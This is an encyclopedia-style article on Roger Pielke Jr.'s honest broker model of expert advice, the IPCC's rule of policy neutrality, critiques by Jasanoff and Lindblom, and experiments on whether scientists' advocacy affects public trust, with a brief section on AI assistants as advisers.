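# The honest broker model of expert advice and policy-relevant neutrality

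## What an honest broker of policy options is

In the study of science and policy, an honest broker is an expert adviser who sets out a decision-maker's options and the consequences of each, and leaves the choice to the decision-maker. The term is short for "honest broker of policy alternatives". Roger Pielke Jr., an American scholar of the politics of science, named the role in *The Honest Broker* (2007), a book aimed mainly at working scientists. Some advisory bodies hold themselves to a similar standard. The best known is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for the world's governments and aims to write reports that are relevant to policy without recommending particular policies.

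### A visitor asks where to eat

In *Four idealized roles of science in policy and politics*, the online edition of the book's first chapter, Pielke (2012) asks readers to imagine that a visitor to their town wants to go out to dinner. The reader, who knows the town, is the expert and can help in four ways.

A pure scientist takes no interest in the visitor's decision and passes on some basic knowledge about nutrition, such as a copy of the US government's *Dietary Guidelines for Americans*. Outside the story, a pure scientist is an expert who publishes findings and takes no part in decisions. Pielke is not sure such people exist, because research grants come with expectations of usefulness. In *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, a later introduction to the framework for his newsletter readers, he says that at most a beginning graduate student paid to be curious might fit the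 role.

In the story as retold in American Scientist's review of the book (2008), a science arbiter is like a hotel concierge who answers a visitor's questions, such as whether the fish restaurant is open on Mondays or has a terrace, but gives no view on where to go. In public life, this role falls mostly to expert committees, such as the panels that review the data on a new vaccine before a regulator approves it.

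An issue advocate steers the visitor towards a favourite restaurant. When Pielke told the story to an audience in Maine in 2015, the advocate sent him and his wife to McDonald's, and he wondered whether such a person owned shares in the company or had a nephew working there (Groening, *Untangling the collision of science and politics*, 2015). An advocate may suggest more than one restaurant, but the role is defined by the wish to leave the visitor with fewer options than before. Pielke thinks most experts fall into advocacy by default, and in *Making sense of science in policy and politics* (2007), the ninth chapter of his book, he calls it a noble role in any democracy.

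An honest broker gives a visitor a list of restaurants, perhaps arranged by location and cuisine. Pielke's usual example is a travel website such as Expedia, where a traveller sees the available flights, with their dates and prices, and picks one. He grants that people fixate on the word "honest". It refers to the adviser's commitment to lay out the possible choices, and a science arbiter or an open advocate can be just as truthful.

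The four roles are ideal types, simplified cases that real advisers resemble to varying degrees. Pielke still intends the set to be complete. Experts sometimes call themselves "science communicators" in the hope of avoiding all four roles, but he rejects that option because an expert in any of them has to communicate.

### How the broker differs from the arbiter and the advocate

The science arbiter and the honest broker both withhold a recommendation, but the arbiter supplies facts while the broker supplies options. In *To assess or to advocate*, an essay about the IPCC, Pielke assigns the arbiter the questions of how and why extreme weather has changed and what to expect next. The broker addresses questions about action. On energy, a broker would cover nuclear power, geothermal, natural gas and carbon capture along with wind and solar, and would give the costs, benefits and obstacles of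 each.

An arbiter waits for the decision-maker's questions, but a broker may raise possibilities that nobody asked about. Pielke counts inventing new options as part of the broker's job. This gives the broker much more discretion, because the broker has to decide which options to include.

Brokers and advocates, by contrast, both discuss options, but an advocate narrows the decision-maker's choice, while a broker widens it or at least makes it clearer. Pielke says a broker tells people what they could do and an advocate tells them what they should do. He does not think a broker is needed when rival campaign groups together cover the whole range of options, because the decision-maker can get the list from them. In his scheme, the role that suits a decision depends on how far people share values and how uncertain the facts are.

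Besides the four roles, Pielke describes a fifth figure, the stealth issue advocate, who promotes an option while claiming only to report the science. In the restaurant story, this might be a local who says that nutrition research points to the fish place on the harbour but doesn't mention a lifelong fondness for fish. The visitor would then mistake the local's preference for a research finding.

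Pielke gave a climate example in the Free Mind Podcast's *Roger Pielke Jr. Podcast Transcript* (2023). People often say that, according to the IPCC, we have to cut emissions by 50% by 2030. They leave out the condition that this cut is needed only if governments want some probability of holding global warming to 1.5 °C, a limit governments chose in political negotiations. Leaving out the condition makes a political goal look like a scientific result.

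The interviewer, the economist Matt Burgess, then described a revised version in which a scientist says that the world will quite likely miss the 1.5 °C target without a 50% cut, explains why this worries him personally, and concludes that we should stop using oil. Pielke called that "perfectly fine". This scientist is still an advocate and asks for as much as the stealth advocate does, but listeners can distinguish the science from his own values and accept one without the other.

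The four roles rest on two older disagreements, which Pielke arranges as a two-by-two grid. The first is about science. In the linear model, the facts must be settled first and can then determine policy. In the stakeholder model, science for policy is never free of values, and the people who will use the knowledge should have some say in how researchers produce it. The second disagreement is about democracy, and Pielke names its two sides after James Madison, the fourth US president, and the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider. In the Madisonian view, politics is a contest of interest groups, and experts join in like everyone else. In Schattschneider's view, the public can choose well only when the alternatives are clear, and experts help by clarifying them.

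| | Linear model of science | Stakeholder model of science |
|---|---|---|
| Madison's view of democracy | Pure scientist | Issue advocate |
| Schattschneider's view of democracy | Science arbiter | Honest broker |

The stealth issue advocate has no cell in the grid. Such an expert claims to be a pure scientist or a science arbiter, the roles in the left-hand column, but acts as an issue advocate, a role in the right-hand column.

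### Three older models of expertise

Pielke's roles describe what a single expert does, while an older scheme from the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas (1929–2026) describes how a society divides work between experts and politicians. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas (1929—2026)* places him in the second generation of the Frankfurt School of critical theory. Sager (2007), in *Habermas' Models of Decisionism, Technocracy and Pragmatism in Times of Governance*, traces the scheme to a 1963 essay on the "scientization" of politics.

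In *Cartography of policy paths*, Edenhofer and Kowarsch (2015) restate the scheme for climate policy by asking who decides a policy's objectives, such as a limit on warming, and who decides the means, such as a carbon tax.

In the technocratic model, researchers choose both the policy goal and the means of reaching it, on the grounds that the problems are too complex for policymakers. Policymakers then only turn the experts' proposals into law. For example, economists might use a cost-benefit analysis to set a warming limit of 1.5 °C and then choose the energy technologies for meeting it.

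In the decisionist model, policymakers alone choose the objectives, because objectives rest on values. Researchers then work out the means without making value judgements of their own. For example, governments would set a 2 °C limit on warming, and researchers would identify the carbon taxes and research spending that meet it at the lowest cost.

In the pragmatic model, researchers, policymakers and the public decide on objectives and means together, in a discussion that follows fair rules. Researchers contribute what they know, but they have no authority to set either the limit or the tax.

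Edenhofer and Kowarsch regard most other models, including Pielke's four roles, as variations or mixtures of these, but the fit is loose. An honest broker, for example, resembles a decisionist expert in leaving values to politicians. But a decisionist expert gives policymakers the means that experts have agreed on, for them to enact, while a broker gives them several sets of means and lets them choose.

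### The IPCC and its rule of neutrality

Pielke thinks a lone expert can rarely act as an arbiter or a broker on a heated issue, because everyone has biases and few people know everything relevant to a decision. He would give both jobs to committees, preferably authoritative ones with good connections to policymakers. The IPCC is a very large committee of this kind.

The World Meteorological Organization and the United Nations Environment Programme set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988. It has 195 member states, a figure it repeated when responding to the United States' announcement that it would withdraw. The panel does no research of its own. Hundreds of scientists volunteer to read and summarize the published literature (IPCC 2024), and thousands of other experts comment on the drafts. Its three working groups cover the physical science of climate, impacts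 and adaptation, and mitigation, which means limiting climate change. Government representatives make the major decisions in plenary sessions, where they also approve a report's short Summary for Policymakers line by line.

These governments want different things from climate policy and use the panel's reports when negotiating treaties, so many of them would find it hard to accept a report that took sides. The rule against taking sides is in paragraph 2 of the *Principles Governing IPCC Work*, which the IPCC (1998) approved in Vienna and has amended several times since. In the October 2013 version, reports "should be neutral with respect to policy", but the same sentence adds that authors may have to deal objectively with scientific, technical and socio-economic factors that matter to particular policies. An IPCC author may therefore write about carbon taxes at any length, as long as the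 discussion is objective.

Paragraph 10 applies the same division in practice. When members cannot agree, differing views on scientific, technical or socio-economic matters go into the scientific document itself, while differing views on policy go into the record of the meeting. The Principles also call for a review at least every five years, and the IPCC (2026) listed such a review as a key item for its March 2026 session in Bangkok.

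In Pielke's terms, a neutral IPCC would act as both a science arbiter on empirical questions and an honest broker on policy questions.

### Relevant, neutral, not prescriptive

The IPCC sums up its rule by describing its work as "policy-relevant and yet policy-neutral, never policy-prescriptive". These are three different requirements, and a sentence or a report can meet one but fail another.

Policy-relevant text bears on a decision that policymakers face. An example is the statement that the world would have to cut its emissions by about half by 2030 to have a fair chance of holding warming to 1.5 °C. Edenhofer and Kowarsch give a fuller test, under which an assessment is relevant to the degree that it identifies the consequences of human actions that matter to society, or helps people understand the possible responses and what they imply. Much sound science would fail this test. For example,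 climate science depends on knowing the wavelengths at which carbon dioxide absorbs radiation, but a finance minister can't use that knowledge directly.

Policy-neutral text favours no policy. For example, a supporter of either policy could accept the sentence "A carbon tax fixes the price of emissions and leaves their quantity uncertain, while a trading scheme with a fixed cap fixes the quantity and leaves the price uncertain." Neutrality is hard to judge one sentence at a time, though, because it depends on the surrounding text. If the next ten pages dwell on the drawbacks of trading schemes and never mention those of taxes, the report favours taxes, even if each sentence is fair. People disagree about what it would take for a whole report to favour no policy.

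Policy-prescriptive text, which the slogan rules out, tells policymakers which choice to make. An example is "Governments must cut emissions by half by 2030." This sentence has the same figure and date as the policy-relevant sentence above, but it replaces the condition with "must", so the author has chosen the 1.5 °C limit for the reader. The IPCC's fact sheet draws the same distinction. Authors may describe future risks under different scenarios and discuss what each response would imply, but they do not tell policymakers what action to take.

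An assessment can be prescriptive without saying "must". Edenhofer and Kowarsch call an assessment prescriptive whenever it takes a stance, explicit or implicit, on a disputed question of values on which the public has reached no consensus. This wider definition makes "neutral" and "not prescriptive" close in meaning. The lopsided report on carbon taxes contains no instruction, so under a narrow definition it fails to be neutral but isn't prescriptive. Under the wider definition, its implicit stance makes it prescriptive as well.

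### Why the question arises for AI assistants

An AI assistant built on a language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to write replies to whatever a person types. People now ask such programs what to do where no correct answer exists, which raises the question of what role the program should take as an adviser. *Advising or Convincing?* (Pradhan, Fore and colleagues, 2026) gives as examples whether governments should cancel student debt and whether an employee should report a colleague's mistake. At least one developer, Anthropic, has written a rule for such cases. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour Anthropic intends for its assistant, Claude. According to Lawfare, it prescribes "professional reticence" on contested political and social questions, meaning that Claude should present balanced perspectives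 and refrain from advocacy.

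## Choosing whether to answer questions, set out options or advocate

Pielke does not want every expert to become an honest broker. In a column of April 2007 that introduced his book, Pielke wrote that a healthy democracy benefits from all four roles and that the right one depends on the decision. His procedure for choosing comes down to three questions:

1. Do people broadly share the values at stake, and is the scientific uncertainty manageable?
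2. If both are true, does the expert want to guide a specific decision? An expert who does should be a science arbiter, and one who doesn't is a pure scientist.
3. If values conflict or the science is in dispute, does the expert want to widen the choice or narrow it? Widening it is the honest broker's job, and narrowing it is the issue advocate's.

Either a conflict over values or a serious dispute about the science rules out the arbiter's role. Pielke thinks most political issues have at least one of these problems, so most experts who enter politics end up choosing between brokering and advocacy. The procedure leaves that choice to the expert. In his later introduction to the framework, Pielke adds that brokers are especially useful when an issue is stuck in political gridlock or requires highly specialized expertise.

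### Tornado politics and abortion politics

The idea behind the opening question comes from a thought experiment in *Values* (2007), the fourth chapter of Pielke's book. In the American Scientist review's account, the reader imagines being in an auditorium with 50 other people when someone shouts that a tornado is approaching. The group asks "What should we do?" and has to decide whether to shelter in the basement. The reader then imagines the same people asking the same question to decide whether their community should permit abortion.

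Everyone in the first scene wants to survive, so facts about the tornado can settle what the group should do. *Tornado politics and abortion politics* (Pannell, 2007) adds a second option that makes the facts even more important. The basement is fairly safe. A storm shelter some distance away is completely safe, but anyone caught by the tornado on the way there will probably die. With a good forecast of the tornado's path and timing, the group could decide which to choose.

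Facts do much less in the second scene. Research on fetal development or on the safety of different procedures can inform a debate about abortion, as the legal scholar Jonathan Adler accepts in The New Atlantis' *Devaluing Science*, a review of Pielke's book. But no amount of research will bring the two sides together, because they disagree about morality. Pannell lists the features that Pielke gives to each kind of politics, among them these:

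| | Tornado politics | Abortion politics |
|---|---|---|
| What people use information for | Assessing the alternatives | Justifying decisions they have already made |
| The analysis they want | Comprehensive | Selective |
| What they seek | Enlightenment | Power |
| How they argue | Logically | Through narrative |

Pielke says neither kind is better than the other. The labels make that a little hard to believe, especially because the full list also contrasts "rational" with "emotional".

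When scientists treat an abortion-type issue as a tornado-type one, people fight about their values by disputing the science. Pielke's main example is the reaction to *The Skeptical Environmentalist* (2001), in which the Danish statistician Bjørn Lomborg argued that environmental problems are less severe than campaigners say. Many scientists attacked the book's science as though refuting it would also defeat the book's politics. *When Scientists Politicize Science* (Pielke, 2006) examines the two topics on which Lomborg and his critics had discussed policy. On forests, they disagreed about the science but agreed about what to do. On climate, they largely agreed about the science but disagreed about whether the Kyoto Protocol, a treaty to cut greenhouse gas emissions, was worthwhile and practical. In this dispute, at least, agreement on the facts was neither necessary nor sufficient for agreement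 on policy.

A single topic can involve both kinds of decision. On the Free Mind Podcast, Pielke says science arbiters generally handle vaccine approval well, but he counts a scientist's demand that people vaccinate their children as advocacy. An expert on vaccines therefore has to ask which decision is being made before choosing a role.

Urgency complicates the test. In the 2007 column, Pielke applies the roles to a doctor and the parent of a sick child. With time to spare, the parent might ask about particular treatments, or about the whole range of treatments and their likely results. If the child is close to death, Pielke says, the parent might ask the doctor to make all the decisions. Parent and doctor agree almost completely about the goal in that case, so the three questions point to a science arbiter. But no parent would want a doctor who only answered factual questions in such an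 emergency, and the people in the auditorium might feel the same about a meteorologist.

### How the test fits the two-by-two table

Pielke's two-by-two table sorts the roles by what an adviser believes about science and democracy, while the three questions start from the situation. The table's columns match the answers to the first question quite well. The linear column holds the pure scientist and the science arbiter. Under the linear model, facts can settle policy, which is roughly true of a tornado. It is false of abortion, where Pielke recommends the two roles in the stakeholder column, the issue advocate and the honest broker.

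The rows concern what the public needs from experts. Schattschneider thought that nobody, including professors, knows enough to run a government. *The Dilemmas of Democracy* (Pielke, 2025) quotes his description of democracy as "a form of collaboration of ignorant people and experts". People can buy a car without being engineers if they can judge the results and know whom to rely on. The arbiter and the broker are both in Schattschneider's row because they help other people choose.

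Madison's row, where politics is a contest of interest groups, includes both the issue advocate and the pure scientist. The issue advocate joins one of the groups. The pure scientist fits less easily because, according to naturalsciences.ch's *Model 7*, a Swiss guide to the roles of researchers, pure scientists do not see themselves as part of an interest group. Perhaps they are best read as publishing their results and letting the groups argue over them.

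### A panel on the Hubble telescope

In 2004 a panel of the US National Research Council recommended that NASA use some of the space shuttle's limited resources to extend the life of the Hubble Space Telescope. Pielke criticized the panel in his 2006 article, and the case is good for trying out the procedure.

Some of what NASA needed to know was technical. Engineers could estimate how long the telescope would last without a visit and how likely a repair was to work, and a panel of science arbiters could have reported those estimates and their uncertainty. But a shuttle flight used for Hubble can't be used for anything else. Astronomers are likely to value the telescope more than people with other plans for the shuttle do, and engineers can't estimate how much astronomy would justify a flight. Since the decision fails the test on values, the panel's choice was between brokering and advocacy.

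It acted as an advocate by recommending one course of action. Pielke would have preferred a broker's report, which might have compared the extension with a replacement telescope and with doing nothing, giving the cost of each option and the observations astronomers would lose.

Pielke also calls the recommendation suspect because many of the panel's members had a professional interest in keeping Hubble going. This argument is weaker because his evidence is about who sat on the panel, not how they reasoned. He asks whether the panel considered other options and why it rejected them, but he doesn't answer. A panel with no astronomers might have reached the same conclusion. The procedure can identify a value judgement that the panel made on NASA's behalf, but it can't show that the judgement was wrong.

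### Why Pielke gives brokering to committees

Pielke prefers committees partly because one person's knowledge is limited and partly because of the way campaigners recruit scientists. In a September 2006 column, he borrows the phrase "excess of objectivity" from Daniel Sarewitz, another scholar of science policy. Different disciplines and methods produce so many legitimate results on a disputed issue that each side can find some to suit it, and the experts then cancel each other out.

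For example, in the spring of that year, the free-market group Tech Central Station promoted scientists who thought global warming had little effect on hurricanes. Late in the summer, an environmental group worked with scientists who believed warming was the main reason for stronger hurricane activity. A reader who heard from only one group would have learned only one side of an ongoing scientific debate.

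Kerry Emanuel, a hurricane expert at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote a joint statement with nine colleagues from both sides of the debate about warming and hurricanes. They still disagreed about warming, but they agreed that the main hurricane problem for the United States was the growth of population and wealth on vulnerable coasts. This gave policymakers useful information even though the scientific dispute remained unsettled. Pielke admired the statement but noted that the major media, except for the *New York Times*, and campaign groups almost completely ignored it.

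Committees can still go wrong, and some of the best evidence comes from Pielke himself. His examples include the Hubble panel and the panel of 32 advisers to the US Food and Drug Administration that voted in 2005 on three painkillers with possible side effects. According to a *New York Times* report that Pielke quotes, ten of the advisers had recently consulted for the drugs' makers. Those ten voted 9 to 1 to keep Bextra on the market and 9 to 1 to let Vioxx return. Their votes reversed both results, since the other advisers voted 12 to 8 to withdraw Bextra and 14 to 8 to keep Vioxx off the market.

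In *Can Science Policy Advice Be Disinterested?*, a 2008 review of Pielke's book in Issues in Science and Technology, Bruce Smith calls an honest broker with no interests, agenda or prior values "a unicorn". Pielke accuses the IPCC of stealth advocacy and recommends broad committees as a safeguard, but Smith points out that the IPCC is already a broad committee.

Pielke has a partial answer to each complaint. He does not expect to find people without biases, and he would rather appoint panels with their members' politics known. A 2004 National Research Council report had called it inappropriate to ask candidates for advisory panels about their party or voting record. Pielke pointed out that the panel that produced the report had equal numbers of people who had served under Republican and Democratic administrations. In his 2006 article, he says the IPCC did not consider policy alternatives,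 so readers who wanted to know what its findings meant for action had to ask advocates. On this view, a committee with a broad membership won't act as an honest broker unless someone also asks it to set out options.

It would help to know whether such committees improve decisions. Currey and Clark (2009), in *Roger A. Pielke, Jr., The honest broker*, a largely admiring review, complained that the book names a few candidates, such as the former US Office of Technology Assessment, without giving specific examples of their achievements. They also wanted to know how such committees would fit into existing political and legal systems. Pielke (2009), in *Review of The Honest Broker in Policy Sciences*, called their criticism "well taken".

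### Why he accepts open advocacy

Scientists are citizens, and Pielke thinks they have as much right to campaign as anyone else. One person can also hold different roles on different issues. In *Five Modes of Science Engagement*, Pielke (2015) lists some causes of his own: a carbon tax, reform of FIFA (the world governing body of football) and an end to "sex testing" in Olympic sports. At the same time, he was helping a National Research Council committee with arbitration and brokering.

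Some early reviewers read Pielke's book as an attack on advocacy. Currey and Clark replied that he objects only when scientists hide their advocacy. In their account, he asks scientists to say when they are advocating, and not to pretend that the science dictates their position or that everyone shares their values.

Pielke doesn't think good intentions excuse stealth advocacy. Two members of the US National Academy of Sciences told him they only wanted to improve public understanding of their subject, without taking sides. He thought the issue was already so politicized that one side or the other would use whatever they said, making them stealth advocates anyway. This stretches the definition he gives earlier in the same essay, where a stealth advocate is an expert who seeks to hide advocacy behind science. By his account, the two academicians had nothing to hide. The wider meaning also leaves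 very little room for an individual science arbiter on a heated issue, where almost any factual answer will help one side.

Even open advocacy takes up time that scientists could spend creating new options. During the dispute over regulating chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), industrial chemicals that damage the ozone layer, some scientists argued for or against regulation while others worked on substitutes. The substitutes were practical and affordable, which helped to win industry's support for regulation. Pielke suspects that the dispute would have lasted much longer if the inventors had joined it instead. He thinks advocacy by scientists may not matter much on abortion, because the options are clear and the sides have already formed. He also expects advocacy to somewhat reduce public trust in science, a prediction researchers have since tested.

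### The line between the two kinds of politics moves

Sheila Jasanoff, a Harvard scholar of science and technology studies, thought Pielke's scheme was too simple. In *Speaking Honestly to Power* (2008), she agreed that policy needs more honest brokers but considered his book a failure.

She argues that no fixed line separates tornado politics from abortion politics, because new knowledge keeps moving issues across it. She writes that people treated racial discrimination as a matter of values alone until biologists showed that skin colour is not associated with significant differences in ability or behaviour. Climate research has made people less tolerant of habits that burn a lot of carbon. New ways of reprogramming cells might end the fight over embryonic stem cells by making embryos unnecessary.

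The stem-cell and CFC examples pose little problem for Pielke, because an expert can ask the three questions again whenever the facts change. Adler uses the stem-cell example in a review that mostly supports Pielke. The race example is less convincing than it looks, since biology undermines discrimination only for people who already believe that different treatment requires a relevant difference. Many opponents of discrimination would reject it whatever biologists found.

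Climate change is the difficult case, because people disagree about whether it is now a tornado-type or an abortion-type issue. Pannell calls it an obvious example of an abortion-type issue that scientists mistake for a tornado. Jasanoff treats it as an issue that knowledge has moved a good way towards the tornado side. The answer partly decides how much say experts should have, so the first question in Pielke's procedure can itself become a political dispute, and he offers no neutral way to answer it.

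Legislators can also move the line between answering a factual question and deciding policy. Under the US Clean Air Act, as Adler describes it in The New Atlantis, regulation follows automatically once the Environmental Protection Agency finds that a pollutant endangers public health. In the 1970s the agency had to work on rules for lead from smelters and other industrial sources, although experts understood that cars were the greater threat. Such laws give companies and campaigners a strong reason to fight over the scientific finding, because it decides the policy. Adler thinks Pielke blames scientists' choices for a problem that these laws create. A toxicologist at the agency could be a model science arbiter and still, in effect, settle the policy with a factual answer. Greater self-awareness would do little to change that, although a different law might.

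### When fewer options serve the public

Jasanoff also denies that a wider choice is always better. In 1984 a British committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock reported on research with human embryos, which some people thought valuable and others thought wrong. The committee set a limit of 14 days, allowing experiments on younger embryos under state regulation but not on older ones. Jasanoff reports the view that this boundary served both science and the public because it was politically acceptable. A committee of honest brokers might have listed a ban, several time limits and no limit, and left the decision to politicians.

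In Pielke's scheme, the Warnock committee was an open issue advocate. Its success is harder to fit into the scheme, because Pielke warns in his 2015 essay that authoritative advisory bodies lose legitimacy when they take up advocacy, but this one seems to have calmed a conflict by doing so. He and Jasanoff also give opposite advice about deadlock. His remedy is to bring in new options, while hers, at least for sharp conflicts over values, may be a compromise that experts negotiate and then recommend. One case that Jasanoff describes in a few sentences can't establish which remedy usually works, but it does give experts a reason to prefer narrowing the options, which Pielke's third question does not.

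Her other example is weaker. Pielke had complained that climate scientists embraced the Kyoto Protocol too eagerly when their findings could have supported many other policies. Jasanoff replies that treaties are starting points that keep countries talking and can change over time, so support for Kyoto could reasonably have meant support for further negotiation. She may be right, but that is a judgement about diplomacy, on which a climate scientist has no more authority than any other well-informed citizen.

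### Values in the making of knowledge

The deepest disagreement is about the facts themselves. Jasanoff is concerned that researchers' priorities and methods contain social preferences that the researchers take for granted. She wants those priorities and methods open to public debate along with the policies. She does not object to gathering knowledge before acting, and says that in this sense everyone believes in the linear model.

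Pielke had accepted part of this before her review appeared. His 2006 article quotes Jasanoff's statement that studies of science advice leave "in tatters" the notion that advisers can keep to technical issues. He concludes that advisers should therefore discuss policy openly and offer several options. Jasanoff's argument also applies to the research behind those options. Suppose that a broker describes five flood defences fairly, but relies on studies that measured damage to property and not what residents would miss about their neighbourhood. The comparison would still favour whichever defences protect expensive houses. The choice of which defences to list can also introduce bias.

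This objection applies more strongly to the science arbiter than to the broker, because the arbiter has to separate factual questions from other questions. Even tornado politics involves a value judgement, since a forecaster has to decide how many false alarms are worth accepting to avoid one missed tornado. Jasanoff proposes that advisers act as "honest brokers of scientific alternatives" who disclose the limits of their information and how uncertain they are. A broker of policy options could do this too, so Pielke can accept her proposal and keep that role, but he would find it harder to keep an arbiter who deals only in facts.

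Mark Brown's account of the honest broker partly resembles Jasanoff's. Brown was kinder to the book than Jasanoff was, and Pielke (2009) reprinted his description of it as "an accessible and stimulating guide". Brown (2008), *Review of Roger S. Pielke, Jr., The Honest Broker*, describes honest brokers as combining the concerns of the people affected with the available science. The review gives the Office of Technology Assessment as an example, in a passage quoted in the blog post *Honest Brokers and Concern Trolls* (2009). The Office's reports set out several possible policies and connected them to the scientific and political disputes surrounding the issue. A travel website such as Expedia does much less, since it has no scientific disagreements to explain. Brown adds that the work draws on so many perspectives that interdisciplinary bodies usually do it.

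### Lindblom's thoughtful partisans

Charles Lindblom, a political scientist at Yale, doubted that experts could be neutral in policy disputes. In *From Honest Brokers to Thoughtful Partisans?*, Dotson (2022) describes Lindblom's view that no expert has the time, information or value-free viewpoint to work out which policy is in the public interest, and that every analysis serves some group. Lindblom wanted experts to admit this and become "thoughtful" partisans, who say openly whose interests and values guide their work but remain honest with the data. Unlike Pielke's issue advocates, they try to help opposing groups solve a problem rather than narrow the public's choice.

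The proposal depends on Lindblom's view of politics as shifting coalitions that bargain and react to each other until they reach an outcome, sometimes without any official deciding on it. He called this "mutual adjustment". It differs from a travel website, where a customer looks at the alternatives and picks one. In mutual adjustment, an expert can help by finding something opponents could accept. Dotson suggests that on climate change this might mean making plant-based protein cheaper and more convenient, and saying less about the need to give up animal products.

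Dotson's best example is the Toxics Use Reduction Institute in Massachusetts. Companies there pay fees for using toxic chemicals. A fee alone might tempt them to conceal what they use or to switch to a less familiar chemical that is just as harmful. The institute therefore works with companies and regulators to find safer substitutes at a reasonable cost and plan the switch. Its scientists take a side, since they want companies to use less toxic material, but they can make progress without first proving exactly how much harm each chemical does. Dotson concedes that this approach tends to bring gradual change.

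Dotson also discusses CFCs, but he draws nearly the opposite lesson to Pielke's. Both think substitutes made regulation possible. Pielke praises the inventors for staying out of the political argument, but Dotson points out that Greenpeace, a campaign group with very firm views on the subject, hired engineers to develop a CFC-free refrigerant. Partisans can evidently also create new options, a job Pielke assigns to honest brokers.

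Advocates can also be good sources of information. Smith recalls that at a conference in 2003 he asked two senior congressional staff members, a Republican and a Democrat, where they would turn first for scientific advice. Both said they would ask their favourite lobbyist. They explained that lobbyists answer quickly and present both sides fairly, because giving out false information ends a lobbyist's career. This is only one anecdote, but it fits Pielke's concession that brokers are unnecessary where campaign groups together cover the whole range of options. The arrangement works less well for people who can't afford a lobbyist.

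Pielke's more recent writing suggests that he would disagree with Lindblom about partisan institutions. In *The Politicization of Expertise*, Pielke (2025) blames part of the public's loss of confidence in experts on universities and scientific organizations that have become openly partisan. He accepts individuals who advocate openly, but openness does not reassure him about an institution. One practical reason to treat them differently is that anyone who distrusts one scientist can listen to thousands of others, while a country may have only one national academy. People who come to see that academy as a political opponent can't easily find a replacement.

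## What experiments and surveys show about advocacy and trust

Like Pielke, many scientists expect advocacy to make the public trust them less. In *What Role for Experts in the Climate Debate?*, Alvarez quotes the British climate researcher Tamsin Edwards, who wrote in 2013 that "advocacy by climate scientists has damaged trust in the science". If she is right, advisers have a practical reason to avoid advocacy, whatever they think of Pielke's views on democracy.

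Most experiments on the subject show people an invented scientist and vary what the scientist says. The results depend on what counts as advocacy, because arguing for a policy, endorsing a candidate and coming across as a supporter of one party have quite different effects.

### Arguing for a policy

In the summer of 2014, John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University asked over 1,200 American adults to read a biography and a single Facebook post by "Dr Dave Wilson", a fictional climate scientist. One of the researchers describes the experiment in The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust?* The posts ranged from reporting a finding to supporting a specific policy, and represented six levels of advocacy, according to Eos' *Scientist Credibility Unhurt by Climate Advocacy, Study Suggests*.

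Wilson's credibility hardly changed from one post to another, except that it fell when he supported nuclear power. Trust in climate scientists as a group also held up. The publisher's release, *Public may be more accepting of advocacy* (2017), reports that the climate scientist Simon Donner welcomed the results in a commentary but warned colleagues not to treat them as "a green light" to say anything they liked.

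The exception for nuclear power suggests that the choice of policy matters more than the act of advocating. *Controversy matters* (Beall, Myers and colleagues, 2017) tested this with 2,453 American adults. They read a scientist's statement about flu, marijuana, severe weather or climate change that gave only information, added an uncontroversial solution, or added a controversial one. *Correction* (Beall, Myers and colleagues, 2019) fixed data errors that had made several coefficients wrong. In the corrected results, a controversial solution lowered the scientist's credibility on flu (a coefficient of −0.38, compared with information only) but raised it on severe weather (+0.26). It made no clear difference on marijuana or climate change. Much of the effect came from the motives readers saw in the scientist, especially a wish to serve or persuade the public.

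A more recent experiment compared two of Pielke's roles by name. In *The effect of advocacy on perceived credibility of climate scientists*, van Sebille, Weel and colleagues (2026) adapted a Dutch question-and-answer website's article about replacing garden tiles with plants into two versions, one by a science arbiter and one by an issue advocate who told readers to get rid of their tiles. In January 2025, 996 Dutch adults each read one version and rated its fictional author on a seven-point scale.

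Readers rated the advocate slightly higher, but by 0.2 points at most, since average ratings in all groups lay between 5.1 and 5.3. The gain came mainly from readers who found the advocate more sensitive and caring. Readers who were less worried about climate change rated the advocate a little lower than the arbiter, while more worried readers did the opposite. Overall, the advocate's readers were no more likely to feel they should do something about their gardens.

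Gardening is one of the mildest subjects in climate policy, and most readers rated the author so highly that there was little room for improvement. The advocate also mentioned removing the tiles from his own garden. Readers may have liked him for following his own advice, a reaction that has little to do with whether scientists should recommend policies.

### Endorsing a candidate

In October 2020 the journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for US president. In *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, Zhang (2023) tested how learning of the endorsement affected people. In the summer of 2021, 4,260 American adults read either a summary of the endorsement or an announcement about the journal's new visual design. The analysis covers the 3,885 who preferred either Biden or Donald Trump.

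Among Trump supporters, news of the endorsement cut trust in *Nature* as a well-informed source by 0.85 standard deviations, a large effect by the usual conventions, and trust in its impartiality by 0.63. Biden supporters' trust rose by only 0.11 on the first measure and did not change significantly on the second.

Zhang also let participants choose among sources for articles on how well vaccines worked against new COVID-19 variants. About 37% of Trump supporters in the control group asked for *Nature*'s article, compared with about 23% of those who had read about the endorsement. This is more worrying than the survey answers, because people were turning down information that could affect their health. Trump supporters' trust in American scientists in general also fell, though only by 0.13 to 0.16 standard deviations. The endorsement had almost no effect on participants' views of the two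 candidates.

Trump supporters who had thought an endorsement very unlikely lost two to three times as much trust as those who were sure *Nature* had made one. In an earlier experiment by Rabinovich and colleagues (2012), which van Sebille and colleagues cite, a persuasive tone also reduced trust when it clashed with what people expected from the scientist. An organization with a reputation for staying out of politics may therefore lose more trust through advocacy than a campaign group would.

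Zhang measured trust in a single session, so the damage may have faded within days. An endorsement from a journal less famous than *Nature* might also do less harm to trust in scientists in general. The result fits Pielke's view that partisanship is worse in institutions than in individuals, but doesn't confirm it. Kotcher's experiment had an individual supporting policies and Zhang's had an institution supporting a candidate, so comparing them can't show how much of the difference comes from the speaker and how much from the message.

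### Coming across as a partisan

In *Politicized Scientists*, Alabrese, Capozza and Garg (2025) studied individual scientists who reveal their politics on social media. Between 2016 and 2022, 44% of the 97,737 American academics they studied on Twitter took a side on at least one of five contested topics, such as abortion or immigration, compared with 7% of other American users.

They then showed 1,704 American adults five invented scientists, each with a short Twitter biography and a real tweet that either signalled a political leaning or was neutral. The scientists' sex, field, seniority and university varied at random. Participants rated each scientist's credibility from 0 to 10. The table gives the change in rating relative to the neutral scientist.

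| Scientist's apparent politics | All respondents | Democratic respondents | Republican respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong Democrat | −11% | Little change | −26% |
| Moderate Democrat | −7% | Little change | −16% |
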